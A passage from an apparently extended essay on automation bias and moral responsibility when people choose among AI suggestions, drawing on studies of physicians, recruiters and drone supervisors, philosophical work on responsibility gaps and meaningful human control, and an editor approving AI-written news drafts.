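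The sources strongly affected whether physicians changed their minds. When a physician was right and the model wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if none of the sources seemed to support the model, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. These numbers are small, and the physicians themselves judged whether a source supported the model, so a persuasive wrong answer may have influenced both that judgment and their final answer. Still, a link to a source can evidently reassure readers even when the answer is wrong.

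Rates of automation bias depend heavily on which decisions the researcher includes. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians gave up a right answer 17 times after wrong advice from the model. That is 2% of all 736 decisions, but 35% of the 48 decisions in which the physician began right and the model was wrong. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a rate of about 7% among medical experts who estimated how much of a tissue sample was tumour. That rate is 38 reversals divided by all 560 assessments made with AI, including those where the AI was right. A deployer who wants to know whether its checkers will catch the AI's errors needs the rate among cases where the AI was wrong.

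### When a person and an AI do worse together

Adding a human chooser can make a good AI system worse if the person sometimes introduces errors as well as catching them. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled more than 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI performed 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The combination outperformed both when people were better than the AI, but adding a person lowered performance when the AI was better. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a successor in which AI agents find and add new studies, now puts the average loss at 0.35 standard deviations.

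If an AI system is right in 90 cases out of 100, a reviewer who fixes five of its ten mistakes but wrongly overrules eight of its correct answers brings the total down to 87. That is worse than the system alone, but it may still be much better than the reviewer alone. In *Simulated AFRS as decision-aids in face matching*, Carragher and Hancock (2022) found that people with a face recognition aid improved but never reached the aid's own accuracy. They often left its errors uncorrected, even on pairs of faces that people find easy, and overruled many of its correct decisions.

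Trials with physicians follow a similar pattern. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested access to GPT-4 as a diagnostic aid. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that access brought no significant improvement over conventional resources, although the model alone did very well. Unlike the earlier trial, a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* also reviews, found that doctors improved with AI, whether it gave the first opinion or the second. As in the earlier trial, however, they did not clearly beat the AI working alone.

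People might improve gender balance as well as accuracy. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, a Danish recruitment firm whose software recommends applicants from a database. Recruiters who reviewed the recommendations and then searched for more people themselves produced more gender-balanced lists than either the software alone or recruiters who skipped the recommendations. Recruiters chose when to use the software, often according to how difficult the vacancy seemed, so differences between vacancies may explain part of the result.

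HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports the opposite result. In its experiment, people used AI recommendations to choose among five applicants, and they went along with the AI's racial bias unless it was obvious. The Danish recruiters could look beyond the software's list and did not see applicants' names or gender, whereas people in the experiment could choose only from the five, whose names and affiliations hinted at race.

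### Narrowing the options with prediction sets

A system can rule out unlikely answers and leave the person to choose among the rest, instead of recommending one. The remaining options form a *prediction set*. In the usual method, conformal prediction, the designer uses past cases with known answers to find a cut-off that the correct option's score passed in, say, 95% of them. In each new case, the system shows every option that scores above the cut-off. As long as new cases resemble the old ones, about 95% of the sets will contain the correct option. The set is longer when the system's prediction is less certain.

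Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, compared strict and lenient versions of a system in a large study in which people labelled images. The strict version required people to pick from the set of labels the system showed them, while the lenient version also let them choose "Other" and give a label from outside the set. People answered more accurately with the strict version, and they did better with smaller sets unless the images were very easy.

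A later paper, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (2024), explains why restricting people to the set helped. When people could choose an answer outside the set, they gained fewer correct answers in cases where the set was wrong than they lost in cases where it was right. With 95% coverage, the sets for 950 of 1,000 images contain the correct answer, so a person can gain at most 50 correct answers by going outside the set. Doing so for 6% of the 950 would cause 57 errors, which is more than those gains could offset.

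The way the set signals uncertainty also seems to help. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell and colleagues (2024) compared conformal prediction sets with fixed-length lists that contained the right answer equally often. People were more accurate with the conformal sets on all three tasks, by roughly 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations. They can also be slower, because reading and weighing the set takes time.

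Narrowing the options doesn't always help, though. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone and chose an action in each emergency. A simulated AI left them six, four, two or one of the possible actions. In the nine rounds that counted towards accuracy, the right action was always among those left. People were no more accurate with two options than with six. They improved only when a single option was left, but then they contributed almost nothing and felt less responsible for a crash. The AI always removed the worst options first, and people might have avoided those anyway.

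Prediction sets suit tasks with a fixed list of answers, one of them correct. The news firm's editor has no guarantee that the shortlist includes an accurate draft, because all four may repeat the same false accusation. Letting people choose outside the set reduced accuracy in the image task, but in the newsroom, going outside the shortlist is sometimes the only way to avoid publishing the accusation.

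### Which remedies work

The easiest remedy is a warning, but it does little. In a second experiment by Skitka, with 144 students, errors did not fall when the word "Verify" was added to every instruction from the aid, when students were told they must check each instruction, or when a second person helped monitor the screen. Training that described the two kinds of error reduced errors of commission from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but did not affect omissions. The physicians in Pakistan had far more training, but planted errors still lowered their scores.

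Explanations of an AI system's advice can make people's choices worse. *AI Consilium* cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not restore their accuracy. It also cites work by Umerenkov and colleagues, who found that explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis even though the explanations contained errors. The sources in Chanda and colleagues' study helped physicians accept right answers as well as wrong ones, so removing the sources would also lead physicians to accept fewer right answers. Checking that the source supports the answer might help, but someone has to do the checking.

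Judging before seeing the AI's suggestion is more promising, but people who work in this order can still give up correct judgments, as some physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study and some experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* did. Even when people keep their answer, the AI can influence how sure they are. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists read mammograms before seeing the AI's assessment. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason they gave was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgment.

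The clearer benefit of judging first is that it leaves a record. Stewart and Kukucka recommend that users write down a decision before they see the software's scores and document any later change. The news firm's editor could note what the source documents support before opening the drafts. This would take several extra minutes per story, but the log would then show whether the editor had a view independent of the AI.

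Stewart and Kukucka also recommend shuffling the list. This removes the bias toward the top position that Dror and colleagues found, but it hides the software's ranking, which is useful because a true match usually comes first. Examiners may therefore need to compare more prints to find the match. Shortening the list may also help, since Stewart and Kukucka cite research in which longer lists of faces lowered accuracy, but a shorter list is more likely to leave out the right face.

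More time helps less than one might expect. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, experts under time pressure gave in to wrong advice no more often than experts without time pressure, though their estimates ended up further from the truth. White and colleagues let one group of students take as long as they liked with each list of faces, and the students still got more than half of the trials wrong. More time can help an editor check a claim against a source, but it doesn't help if the editor has only four fluent drafts to compare with each other.

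The most cost-effective way to improve choices may be to select people who are good at making them. Individual passport staff in White and colleagues' study scored from 20% to 85%, and the researchers argue that testing people on the actual task would improve results at little cost. The evidence for formal accountability is weaker. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that telling pilots they would be accountable had no significant effect on their errors in a flight simulator. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but a firm can't simply instruct its staff to feel accountable.

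### What a deployer can foresee

A deployer can predict that some editors will approve false drafts they could have caught, even if it can't predict which drafts, because students, pilots, examiners and physicians have all made errors of this kind. Researchers had been documenting automation bias for three decades when the *International AI Safety Report 2026* described it as persisting with new AI tools. A deployer whose only safeguard is a notice asking staff to verify the output is relying on a measure that failed when Skitka tested it.

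It is harder to foresee how often the firm would publish the false accusation. With the worst scorer, the top draft contains a false accusation against the accountant 27.6% of the time. If the editors resisted it as often as Chanda and colleagues' physicians resisted wrong advice, about 65% of the time, and then picked a clean draft, the firm would publish the accusation in about 10% of cases. If they resisted only as often as physicians who thought a source supported the model, the figure would be 18%. Either figure could be far off, because news editors may respond differently from dermatologists.

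The firm can measure its own catch rate. White and colleagues suggest inserting known matches into the lists that staff review. A manager could similarly slip 100 drafts with known false claims into the editors' normal work and block publication of any they approve. That would be enough to estimate the catch rate to within about ten percentage points. White and colleagues cite evidence that people miss more mismatches when mismatches are rare, so the manager would need to spread the test drafts thinly. For the same reason, editors may become worse at catching false drafts as the model writes fewer of them.

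Asking the editors how carefully they check would be easier but less reliable. When Mosier and colleagues asked pilots to describe their decisions, the pilots tended to remember seeing confirming signals that had never appeared.

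## When the person who chooses is morally responsible

A firm can foresee that some of its editors will approve false drafts, but that does not settle whether an editor who approves one deserves blame. Philosophers usually look for enough control over what happened and enough knowledge of it. Matthias (2004) argues in *The responsibility gap* that people are responsible only if they know the particular facts surrounding their action and can freely choose one of a suitable set of alternatives. A scoring program put together the set the editor chooses from, so the editor's responsibility depends heavily on whether that set was suitable.

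### Control over the choice

If the editor could reject all four drafts, they controlled whether the accusation appeared. If instead the firm's software made them publish one of the four, and all four contained the accusation, they controlled only the wording. In that case they might deserve blame for picking the cruellest version, but not for the accusation itself.

Many jobs fall somewhere in between. An editor may have a button for rejecting every draft but know that the firm counts rejections and gives fewer shifts to editors who reject often. How far the risk of losing shifts excuses the editor for approving a harmful draft depends on how serious the harm is and how sure the editor was of it. It would hardly excuse someone who knowingly approved a draft calling an innocent person a thief, but it is a better excuse for an editor who had only a vague doubt.

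A person who makes a nominal choice, one that could not have prevented the outcome, can still be blameworthy if they would have made it anyway. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt imagined a neuroscientist who will make a person perform an act if the person hesitates, but who never has to intervene because the person does it unprompted. Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, holds the person responsible, since the neuroscientist only guaranteed the outcome and did not cause it. A newsroom equivalent would be software that publishes the top draft after an hour if the editor has not picked one. The timer excuses only an editor who would have stopped the story if they could, not one who dislikes the accountant and knowingly publishes a false claim.

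### Knowledge of the falsehood

The editor in the example did not know that the accusation was false. Ignorance excuses people unless they should have known. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a handbook chapter, gives the example of a driver who causes an accident by running a red light, not knowing that this is forbidden. The driver is still responsible, because knowing the rule is part of a driver's role. Similarly, an editor's role includes checking whether a named person did what a story accuses them of.

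How much the editor should have found out depends on what they could check. If the source document named someone else as the thief, the editor could have found the error by reading it for a minute. If finding it required a call to the court, the editor should have made the call or held the story, because an accusation of theft can leave someone unable to earn a living.

People often choose using information from the machine. In another of the chapter's examples, a soldier sends a drone to find a terror suspect, reviews what it reports and orders it to fire, but the drone has found the wrong person because of a manufacturing defect. According to the chapter, the soldier is responsible, but less so than someone who shoots with a pistol, because the decision rested on information from the drone. An editor who relies on a "facts checked" label from the firm's software is in a similar position.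 The editor has very little excuse if the firm has warned that the software misses one false claim in three, but more of the blame belongs to the firm if it has called the software reliable.

People can also lose control and knowledge together. In Faas and colleagues' drone experiment, people without a meaningful choice felt they knew less about the situation and felt less connected to the crash.

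### Tracing blame to an earlier choice

Sometimes a person lacks control or knowledge at the crucial moment because of something they did earlier. *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI* (Khomkhunsorn, 2025) compares two drivers who each kill a pedestrian while intoxicated. One chose to drink, while someone had secretly drugged the other's drink. Neither could control the car, but only the first deserves blame, because that driver could have foreseen the danger when they drank. Philosophers use the term *tracing* for basing blame on an earlier choice that the person did control.

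Lack of time doesn't excuse an editor who wasted the afternoon and opened the shortlist two minutes before the deadline, and lack of warning doesn't excuse one who switched off the alerts about conflicting sources. Neither could have known which false claim would get through, but both could have foreseen that one might. The handbook chapter argues that this is enough to make someone morally responsible, using the example of a driver with epilepsy who knows that a seizure is possible, drives anyway and injures a cyclist.

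Tracing blame to an earlier choice works less well the further back that choice was. Suppose an editor took the job when editors handled ten items a day, and the firm has since raised the number to 200. Taking the job led to the rushed approval, but the editor could not have foreseen that at the time. The manager who raised the number is to blame for the rush. The editor may be at fault for never objecting, but that is a different and usually smaller fault than publishing a falsehood.

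Automation bias partly excuses an editor who reads each draft attentively and still misses the claim, since trained physicians and experienced passport officers miss errors in similar conditions. The excuse is weaker if the editor knew of a better method, such as looking up the accusation before opening the drafts, and didn't use it.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

Matthias argued that when a machine learns, tracing may lead to nobody. The maker of an ordinary machine hands control to its user by specifying what the machine will do. The user is responsible if a candle burns a house down in normal use, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. When a machine changes its behaviour as it learns, nobody can specify in advance what it will do. In one of his examples, a lift that adapts to traffic in an office tower strands an executive for half an hour, and the executive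 misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this. There is a *responsibility gap* when nobody has enough control over what a machine does to take responsibility for it.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer robots*, made a related argument about an autonomous weapon that commits a war crime. The programmers are not to blame if they disclosed the risk, or if the weapon made a choice they could neither control nor predict. Once a weapon really chooses its own targets, the commander's orders no longer determine what it does, so Sparrow thinks the commander is not comparable to someone who fires artillery and accepts that some shells will land off target. Punishing the machine makes no sense unless it can suffer. Since a just war requires that someone be responsible for the deaths it causes, Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is wrong.

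Matthias and Sparrow both doubted that putting a person in charge of the final decision easily solves the problem of responsibility. Matthias discussed software that diagnoses lung cancer where no senior pathologist is available. If every such machine could have an expert to check it, he wrote, nobody would need the machine. Sparrow described a fighter pilot whose display uses AI to mark aircraft as friend or foe, and asked whether the pilot is responsible for an attack when the markings are wrong.

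Matthias's objection is weaker in a newsroom, where checking one accusation can take much less time than writing the story. But it explains why a firm that bought the system to save time will be tempted to cut the checking. Sparrow's question applies directly to the editor, who sees the dispute mainly through four machine-written drafts.

### Replies to the argument

*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) uses "fatalists" for people who think the gap cannot be closed and "deflationists" for those who think existing institutions can cope with it. The handbook chapter is closer to the deflationists. It argues that Matthias and Sparrow require too much control as a condition of responsibility. A commander who deploys an autonomous weapon and a firm that publishes machine-written news both knowingly take a risk, like the driver with epilepsy. The chapter accepts that a gap can remain when nobody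 could have foreseen the harm. That exception doesn't apply to the news firm, because language models are well known for making things up.

*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) calls the responsibility gap a mirage, arguing that because an AI system cannot bear responsibility, all of it falls on designers, deployers and operators. But this doesn't follow. When lightning starts a fire, the lightning isn't to blame, and there may be no person to blame either. Matthias and Sparrow agree that today's machines are not responsible, but they argue that the people may not be responsible either.

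Khomkhunsorn also denies that there is a gap in blame. Some harms are blameless, as when a pedestrian runs out in front of a careful driver. For the rest, he thinks people can be blamed because they set up and supervised the system, even if they did not control each step. He worries more that people who work with AI stop seeing its results as their own doing, and so feel no need to explain them or to prevent the next error. An editor who says "the system ranked it first" may clearly deserve blame, so there is no gap of the kind Matthias described, but the accountant still has no explanation from anyone who accepts the duty to give one.

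Part of the disagreement is about what responsibility is. Oimann and Tollon (2024) observe that researchers in this debate often talk past each other because they don't state their assumptions about it.

In the accountant's case, a gap in blame would be rare. It would arise only if the firm had tested the scorer, told the editor about its faults and allowed enough time, and the editor had checked the claim properly, but a false accusation still got through. Most people would call that an accident. Sparrow accepts that accidents happen in war and objects only to weapons that *typically* leave nobody responsible.

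Even when each accident is blameless, a person can have chosen to accept how often they happen. With the worst scorer, an editor who recognises every false draft but has to publish one of four would still publish the accusation about once in 4,000 items. If every item carried that risk, a newsroom with 200 items a day would publish a false accusation about every 20 days. The editor might be blameless each time, but a manager who knew the rate and still required the editor to publish one of the four drafts would be to blame.

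### Meaningful human control

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed meaningful human control as a standard for keeping people responsible for what autonomous systems do. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) connects this standard to an older theory by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in which people are responsible when the process behind their decisions responds to reasons. The standard has two conditions, *tracking* and *tracing*. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) explain in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that a system tracks a reason if its behaviour would be different if the reason were different. Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or operates the system understands what it can do and is in a position to bear moral responsibility for it.

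Applying the first condition to the news firm means asking whether it would have published the same item if the accusation had been true. A scorer trained on readers' clicks would rate the draft the same either way, and so would an editor who only skims for style. With such a scorer and editor, the process fails to track the truth even though a person made the final choice. Human involvement helps only if the person's judgment responds to the relevant facts. Software that blocked every accusation without a matching court record would do better than this process, even if nobody looked at the item.

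The second condition can fail even when everyone involved is competent. The engineer knows that the scorer gives lively copy higher scores but never reads the stories. The editor knows how an accusation of theft can harm someone but not how the scorer works, so nobody has both kinds of knowledge. The firm could easily fix this by telling the editor which kinds of claim the scorer tends to rank highest.

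A system can also follow every immediate instruction without serving the larger purpose. In an example that Baum and colleagues take from Mecacci, a self-driving car brakes and merges correctly but doesn't act on the driver's wish to get home safely rather than quickly. Similarly, the firm's model might get the length, tone and headline right without reflecting the firm's commitment to fairness.

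The concept of meaningful human control is more useful for designing a process than for assigning blame after it fails. Khomkhunsorn argues that when a system under meaningful human control causes morally unacceptable harm, some person must have failed. That is probably true of the news firm, but assigning blame still requires showing who could have done better, and how.

### Many hands and the nearest person

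In 1996, Helen Nissenbaum warned that computer systems make it harder to hold anyone accountable, partly because so many people contribute to them, a difficulty philosophers call the problem of many hands. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) repeats the warning for AI agents, for which responsibility may become "so diffuse as to lose its bite".

The handbook chapter illustrates it with the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized outside the port of Zeebrugge in March 1987, killing nearly 200 people. An assistant boatman had gone to sleep and left the doors open. Nobody had checked them, and the designers had not fitted lights in the captain's cabin that might have given a warning. The chapter distinguishes this from a responsibility gap because several people were responsible, and the difficulty was finding out who was responsible for what. *Uncovering the gap* argues that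 gaps in individual responsibility for AI amount to the same problem, unless one accepts that collectives can be responsible in their own right.

Good records make it easier to see who did what, but they can't solve every problem with group decisions. Suppose a newsroom publishes a story if most of its three editors find it accurate and most find it newsworthy. Ana thinks it is both. Ben thinks it is accurate but dull, and Cleo thinks it is newsworthy but false. The story has a majority on each question, so it runs, although two of the three editors would have held it back.

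*Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) cites a theorem by Braham and van Hees about procedures of this kind. Under the theorem, a procedure with no responsibility gap must either be a dictatorship, in which one person determines the decision, or fragment responsibility, which roughly means making different people responsible for different aspects of the result. A firm that wants one editor to be clearly responsible therefore has to give that editor real power to decide, not just print their name under the story.

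An editor who is officially in charge but has little real power can become what Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". The person nearest to the failure takes the blame, as a car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash, and this protects the system and the organisations behind it. Ye cites her work to explain how blame can fall on someone who had little meaningful control. An editor who has one minute per item and no access to the sources fits this description well.

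But the person who made the final choice is sometimes the right one to blame. An editor who has an hour, the source documents and the power to reject a draft, but publishes it without reading it, can fairly be blamed for its errors. To judge whether an editor is at fault, one can ask what a careful replacement would have done in the same position. Suppose a firm plants false claims in drafts as a test. If most editors catch most of them, an editor who misses an easy one should explain why. If hardly any editors catch them, the people who designed the job should be the first to explain.

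### Sharing responsibility without dividing it up

Kiener thinks AI creates too many responsible people rather than too few. In his view, people must answer for a harm if they helped cause it and had a duty to guard against that kind of harm, even if they did nothing wrong. He uses Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, runs over a child. The driver doesn't deserve blame, but it would be callous of him to say the death had nothing to do with him. He owes the parents an account of what happened and an assurance that he took care.

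In Kiener's AI version, an engineer's software mistakes a gap in the fog for a clear road and speeds the car up. The car's owner has fitted tyres with less grip. Neither the software's error nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone, and Kiener holds that both the engineer and the owner must answer for it. A larger contribution may mean a stronger duty to answer, or a duty to answer first. But one person's responsibility does not shrink because others contributed. By the same reasoning, the editor, the engineer who trained the scorer and the manager who raised the number of drafts all owe the accountant an answer, and none is excused by what the others did.

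David Shoemaker rejects this kind of responsibility without fault. He thinks people are answerable only for harm that reflects their judgment, and that a faultless person has no judgment to revise. Baum and colleagues defend Kiener by pointing out that the person could have taken precautions earlier, even if they could not have foreseen the particular harm. Like Duff, Baum and colleagues distinguish having to answer for harm from being to blame for it.

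This is a good reason to let the accountant question everyone involved, but it only partly meets Sparrow's concern. Sparrow says the relatives of people killed in war are entitled to know who was responsible and what their reasons were, and Kiener's view could give them that. But Sparrow also wants someone who can fairly be blamed or punished, and a faultless person who explains what happened does not meet that demand.

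Answering for an output can also become a formality. Baum and colleagues warn of "oversight theatre", in which people keep the required records without changing what the system does. Signing off on a draft carries a similar risk. In an earlier paper, *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?*, Kiener asks whether people can take responsibility for harm caused by AI simply by saying so. An editor's signature could plausibly create a duty to explain and correct the story. But the signature can't make blame fair on its own, because it doesn't give the editor knowledge they lacked when they signed.

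In *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Buddeberg (2026) considers responsibility for future change as well as for past results. She draws on Iris Marion Young, who argued that people who take part in an unjust process share responsibility for changing it, whether or not they are to blame for its results. On this view, editors who know that nobody has time to check would share a duty to press for more time, as would managers, who have more power to grant it.

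### Approving targets in seconds

War is the hardest case for these ideas. In April 2024, the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published anonymous Israeli intelligence officers' accounts of Lavender, a system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. According to the report, officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man, although they knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists and described its systems as tools for analysts, who must independently verify that each target is lawful.

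If the officers' account is accurate, the choice about each target was close to nominal. Buddeberg thinks a human in the loop must understand the system and its proposals, be able to weigh the moral and legal issues, and have enough time for a proper review. Twenty seconds would not be enough for this. Confirming that the target is a man also does not protect a man the system has wrongly marked as a militant. An editor can look up an alleged theft in court records, but there may be no record of whether someone belongs to an armed group, so a real check would mean repeating much of the intelligence work.

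The officers would still deserve some blame, because they would have known that about one in ten of their approvals was mistaken, though not which ones. They had little control over any single judgment but more over whether to keep working this way, though refusing orders in wartime can have severe consequences. The commanders who set the procedure and accepted the error rate would deserve more blame, since they had the same knowledge and far more control.

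If the military's account is accurate, analysts had the duty and the means to verify each target, and an analyst who approved a strike after 20 seconds would have broken the rules. That analyst would have a weaker excuse than an officer who followed a procedure that left no time to check. The commanders would deserve less blame, unless they knew that analysts were skipping the check and let it continue.

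### What the chooser never saw

Nobody can fairly blame the editor for not picking one of the 12 drafts that the scorer removed. Ji (2026) argues in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that in larger choices, such as a career, AI systems help determine which options look realistic before anyone decides. Having many options therefore does not guarantee a meaningful choice. Likewise, an editor cannot choose an accurate draft from a shortlist of four that all repeat the same false claim.

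Somebody did control what reached the shortlist, and Baum and colleagues' account of how oversight of AI agents fails helps to identify them. If a manager asked for lively copy and forgot to ask for accuracy, the manager specified the task badly. If the manager asked for accuracy but the scorer rewarded a confident tone, the developer is responsible for a system that did not follow its instructions. And if the logs showed for months that accusations kept ranking highest, whoever was supposed to read the logs failed to do so.

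Developers can reduce their share of the blame by disclosing a fault. Sparrow thinks that when makers have clearly stated a weapon's limitations, those who use it anyway take on the responsibility. But a warning shifts responsibility only to people who receive it. If the developer tells the firm that the scorer favours accusations, and the firm keeps this from the editor, the firm has knowingly given the editor a misleading shortlist. The warning makes the firm's conduct worse, but not the editor's. Disclosure is also a poor excuse for a developer who could easily have fixed the fault.

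### Blame without credit

An editor who chooses among AI drafts may earn blame for a bad one more easily than praise for a good one. Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues (2023), in *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry*, argue that this is often fair. Carelessness is enough for blame, even without intent to harm, while credit takes effort, talent or sacrifice. An editor who approves a draft after a ten-second glance can therefore deserve blame if it is false but little credit if it is brilliant. They predict "achievement gaps" at work, where AI helps produce valuable results that nobody can claim as an achievement.

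The different standards for blame and credit existed long before AI. Someone who passes on a friend's essay without reading it risks blame for its errors but earns no credit for its insights. Generative AI makes this situation much more common because it lets people produce good work with very little effort.

Skilled selection partly answers the objection. Porsdam Mann and colleagues themselves count both talent and effort towards credit, and choosing well can take plenty of both. An editor who chooses far better than most colleagues, as the specialist passport examiners do, deserves credit for the choice but not for the sentences, much as a talent scout deserves credit only for finding the singer.

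Skill is harder to prove than carelessness. An editor who picks at random will choose the best of four drafts a quarter of the time, so one good pick shows very little. The chance of doing it ten times in a row by luck is about one in a million. By contrast, approving a single draft without reading it can be enough to justify blame. Readers also never see the false drafts that a good editor rejected. A firm that keeps those drafts, with the editor's reasons for rejecting them, has evidence of skill to weigh against the occasional mistake.

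## How choosers and onlookers assign credit and blame

When someone chooses among an AI system's suggestions, both the chooser and people who hear about the result judge how responsible the chooser is. Either judgment may fail to reflect what the chooser could control or know.

### Feeling responsible for a crash

The drone study by Faas and colleagues is the experiment closest to the editor's situation. A simulated AI left participants with six, four, two or one of the possible actions. Each participant watched ten 40-second videos of a drone in flight and had seven seconds to choose an action when the drone ran into trouble, such as strong wind or a low battery. After the last flight, participants rated statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" from 1 to 7.

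People felt less responsible when the AI left them only one of six actions to choose from than when it left them two, four or all six. Felt responsibility did not differ measurably among those last three groups. Ratings of the AI's responsibility also differed between the one-action and six-action groups, but ratings of its developer's responsibility did not change significantly.

The crash that participants rated was in the last flight, which Faas and colleagues had made impossible to save so that everyone would experience at least one crash. People with six buttons could not prevent it any more than people with one, yet they felt more responsible. They had made real choices in the nine earlier flights and probably assumed that they had one in the tenth. Faas and colleagues conclude that people feel responsible only when they have a meaningful choice, but the last flight suggests that apparent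 choice can be enough. By the same logic, a firm could make its editor feel responsible for the accusation against the accountant by showing four drafts that all contain it. Faas and colleagues warn that designers may be tempted to offer such "pseudo-choices".

Participants could also reject every action, but they did so in fewer than 2% of decisions. This figure is weak evidence of how often editors would refuse a shortlist, because rejecting every draft protects the accountant, whereas doing nothing would not have saved the drone.

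Overall, only people with a single action chose more accurately. But *Give Me a Choice* by Faas, Bergs and colleagues (2024), a fuller account of the same experiment, reports that in the first flight, people with six actions were about 15 percentage points less accurate than people with two. By the ninth flight, the gap had almost disappeared. Narrowing the options may therefore help beginners most.

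People with a single action also felt less autonomous and found the work less meaningful, and both gaps widened as the experiment went on. In the other groups, those who felt more autonomous chose more accurately. But participants learned after each flight whether they had saved the drone, so their success may have caused the feeling of autonomy rather than resulted from it.

The participants were online volunteers, presumably with little experience of drones, and no real drone was at risk. The AI's options included the right action on every flight except the last, when there was no right action. An editor who knows that the scorer sometimes drops the best draft might feel quite differently about choosing from the rest.

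### Predicted, measured and felt responsibility

Unlike Faas and colleagues, Douer and Meyer measured how much each person actually contributed. In two laboratory experiments, they used their ResQu measure, which is the share of a person's choices that the system's output doesn't explain.

In the first, 60 students played a quality inspector who accepts or rejects items according to the length of a rectangle. Defective items tended to be longer, but the two ranges overlapped, and a red or green signal showed how a system had classified each item. Judging by length alone, half of the students could get about 69% of items right because the overlap was large, while the others had a smaller overlap and could get about 87% right. Every student worked with two systems, one right 69% of the time and the other 87%. Afterwards they rated their own contribution from 1 to 7.

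| Student's own ability | System's accuracy | Predicted share | Measured share | Felt contribution (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 69% | 69% | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| 69% | 87% | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| 87% | 69% | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| 87% | 87% | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The contribution students felt they made rose and fell with their measured contribution, so they had a fairly good idea of how much they were adding. The prediction was far off in only one case. Weak students with the accurate system should have followed its signal nearly always, but they overruled it so often that their share reached 46%. Together, these students and the system performed at the equivalent of about 84% correct, below the system's own 87%, so the students would have done better to ignore the rectangles and follow the signal. Douer and Meyer attribute this to overconfidence, which gave the students a larger share in a worse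 result. Skitka found the opposite error, automation bias, among students who had several instruments to watch.

The students' sense of how much they had contributed depended more on how good they thought the system was than on how much they had actually contributed. If editors are similar, a firm that praises its scorer may make them feel less responsible, even if they choose exactly as before.

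Douer and Meyer also asked whether a human who uses such a system "remains responsible" for the classification. Weak students who had used the accurate system rated their own contribution at 2.5 but their agreement that the human remains responsible at 4.3. Douer and Meyer rescaled the two sets of answers and concluded that people judge others much as they judge themselves. Alternatively, the students may have seen no contradiction in contributing little to a decision and remaining responsible for it.

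In the second experiment, 30 students did the harder task with two systems that were equally good at telling defective items from intact ones. One was set to catch almost every defect, but it also flagged 65% of the intact items. Because this setting did not suit the students' own scoring rules, the model predicted that their share in the outcome would rise from 12% to 73%. Across the two experiments, the model's predictions correlated strongly with both measured and felt responsibility. The news firm's scorer resembles the second system, because it rewards liveliness while the editor cares about accuracy. Even if the scorer is very good at spotting lively copy, the editor has reason to depart from its ranking often, and would then have a larger share in the outcome.

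### Decisions that users do not notice

Unlike the inspectors, who could see every verdict the system gave, a person who works with a language model may not notice how many small decisions it has made. In *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026) used a language model to trace the source of each requirement in a conversation, such as a rest stop after lunch in a travel plan. In 638 real chat logs, people did 75–89% of the work of setting goals. The AI's share was larger for specific requirements, at about a third in academic writing and nearly half in data analysis.

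Kim and colleagues had ten people plan a trip with a language model and rate their own contribution before and after seeing an analysis of their conversation. Participants' ratings of how much of the work they had done fell by an average of 1.8 points on a five-point scale. Ratings of their part in setting the goals changed by an average of one point, but some rose and others fell, so the mean rose by only 0.2. Nine of the ten said they had noticed something new, and one remarked that although the result was fine, "I didn't necessarily make the micro decisions". The sample was very small, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the scores participants saw may have swayed them.

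Vague instructions leave more of these decisions to the AI. In simulated conversations, the AI's share of new requirements rose from 31% to 70% when the simulated user gave only loose hints. A manager at the news firm who asks for "something on the dispute" in effect leaves the choice of whether to name anyone to the AI.

Drafts also influence the people who read them. Kim and colleagues examined a small sample of requirements that users had introduced under the AI's influence, and 60% were reactions to something it had just produced. An editor who sees four drafts that all open with the theft may come to think the story needs that opening, and later remember this as their own editorial judgment.

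### Credit and blame for AI-assisted text

Onlookers usually know even less about how a text was produced. In *Credit and blame for AI–generated content* (2024), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues told 1,802 people in four countries about Robin, who skimmed a blog post and published it. The post contained either useful information or harmful disinformation. Robin had written it without AI, with a standard language model, or with a model trained on Robin's earlier writing. Participants rated Robin's credit or blame from 0 to 100. The table shows how the ratings changed when Robin used AI. Asterisks mark statistically significant changes.

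| Country | Credit, standard model | Credit, personalised model | Blame, standard model | Blame, personalised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | −18.5* | −4.2 | +11.4* | +13.2* |
| United States | −24.7* | −7.2 | +5.5 | +2.7 |
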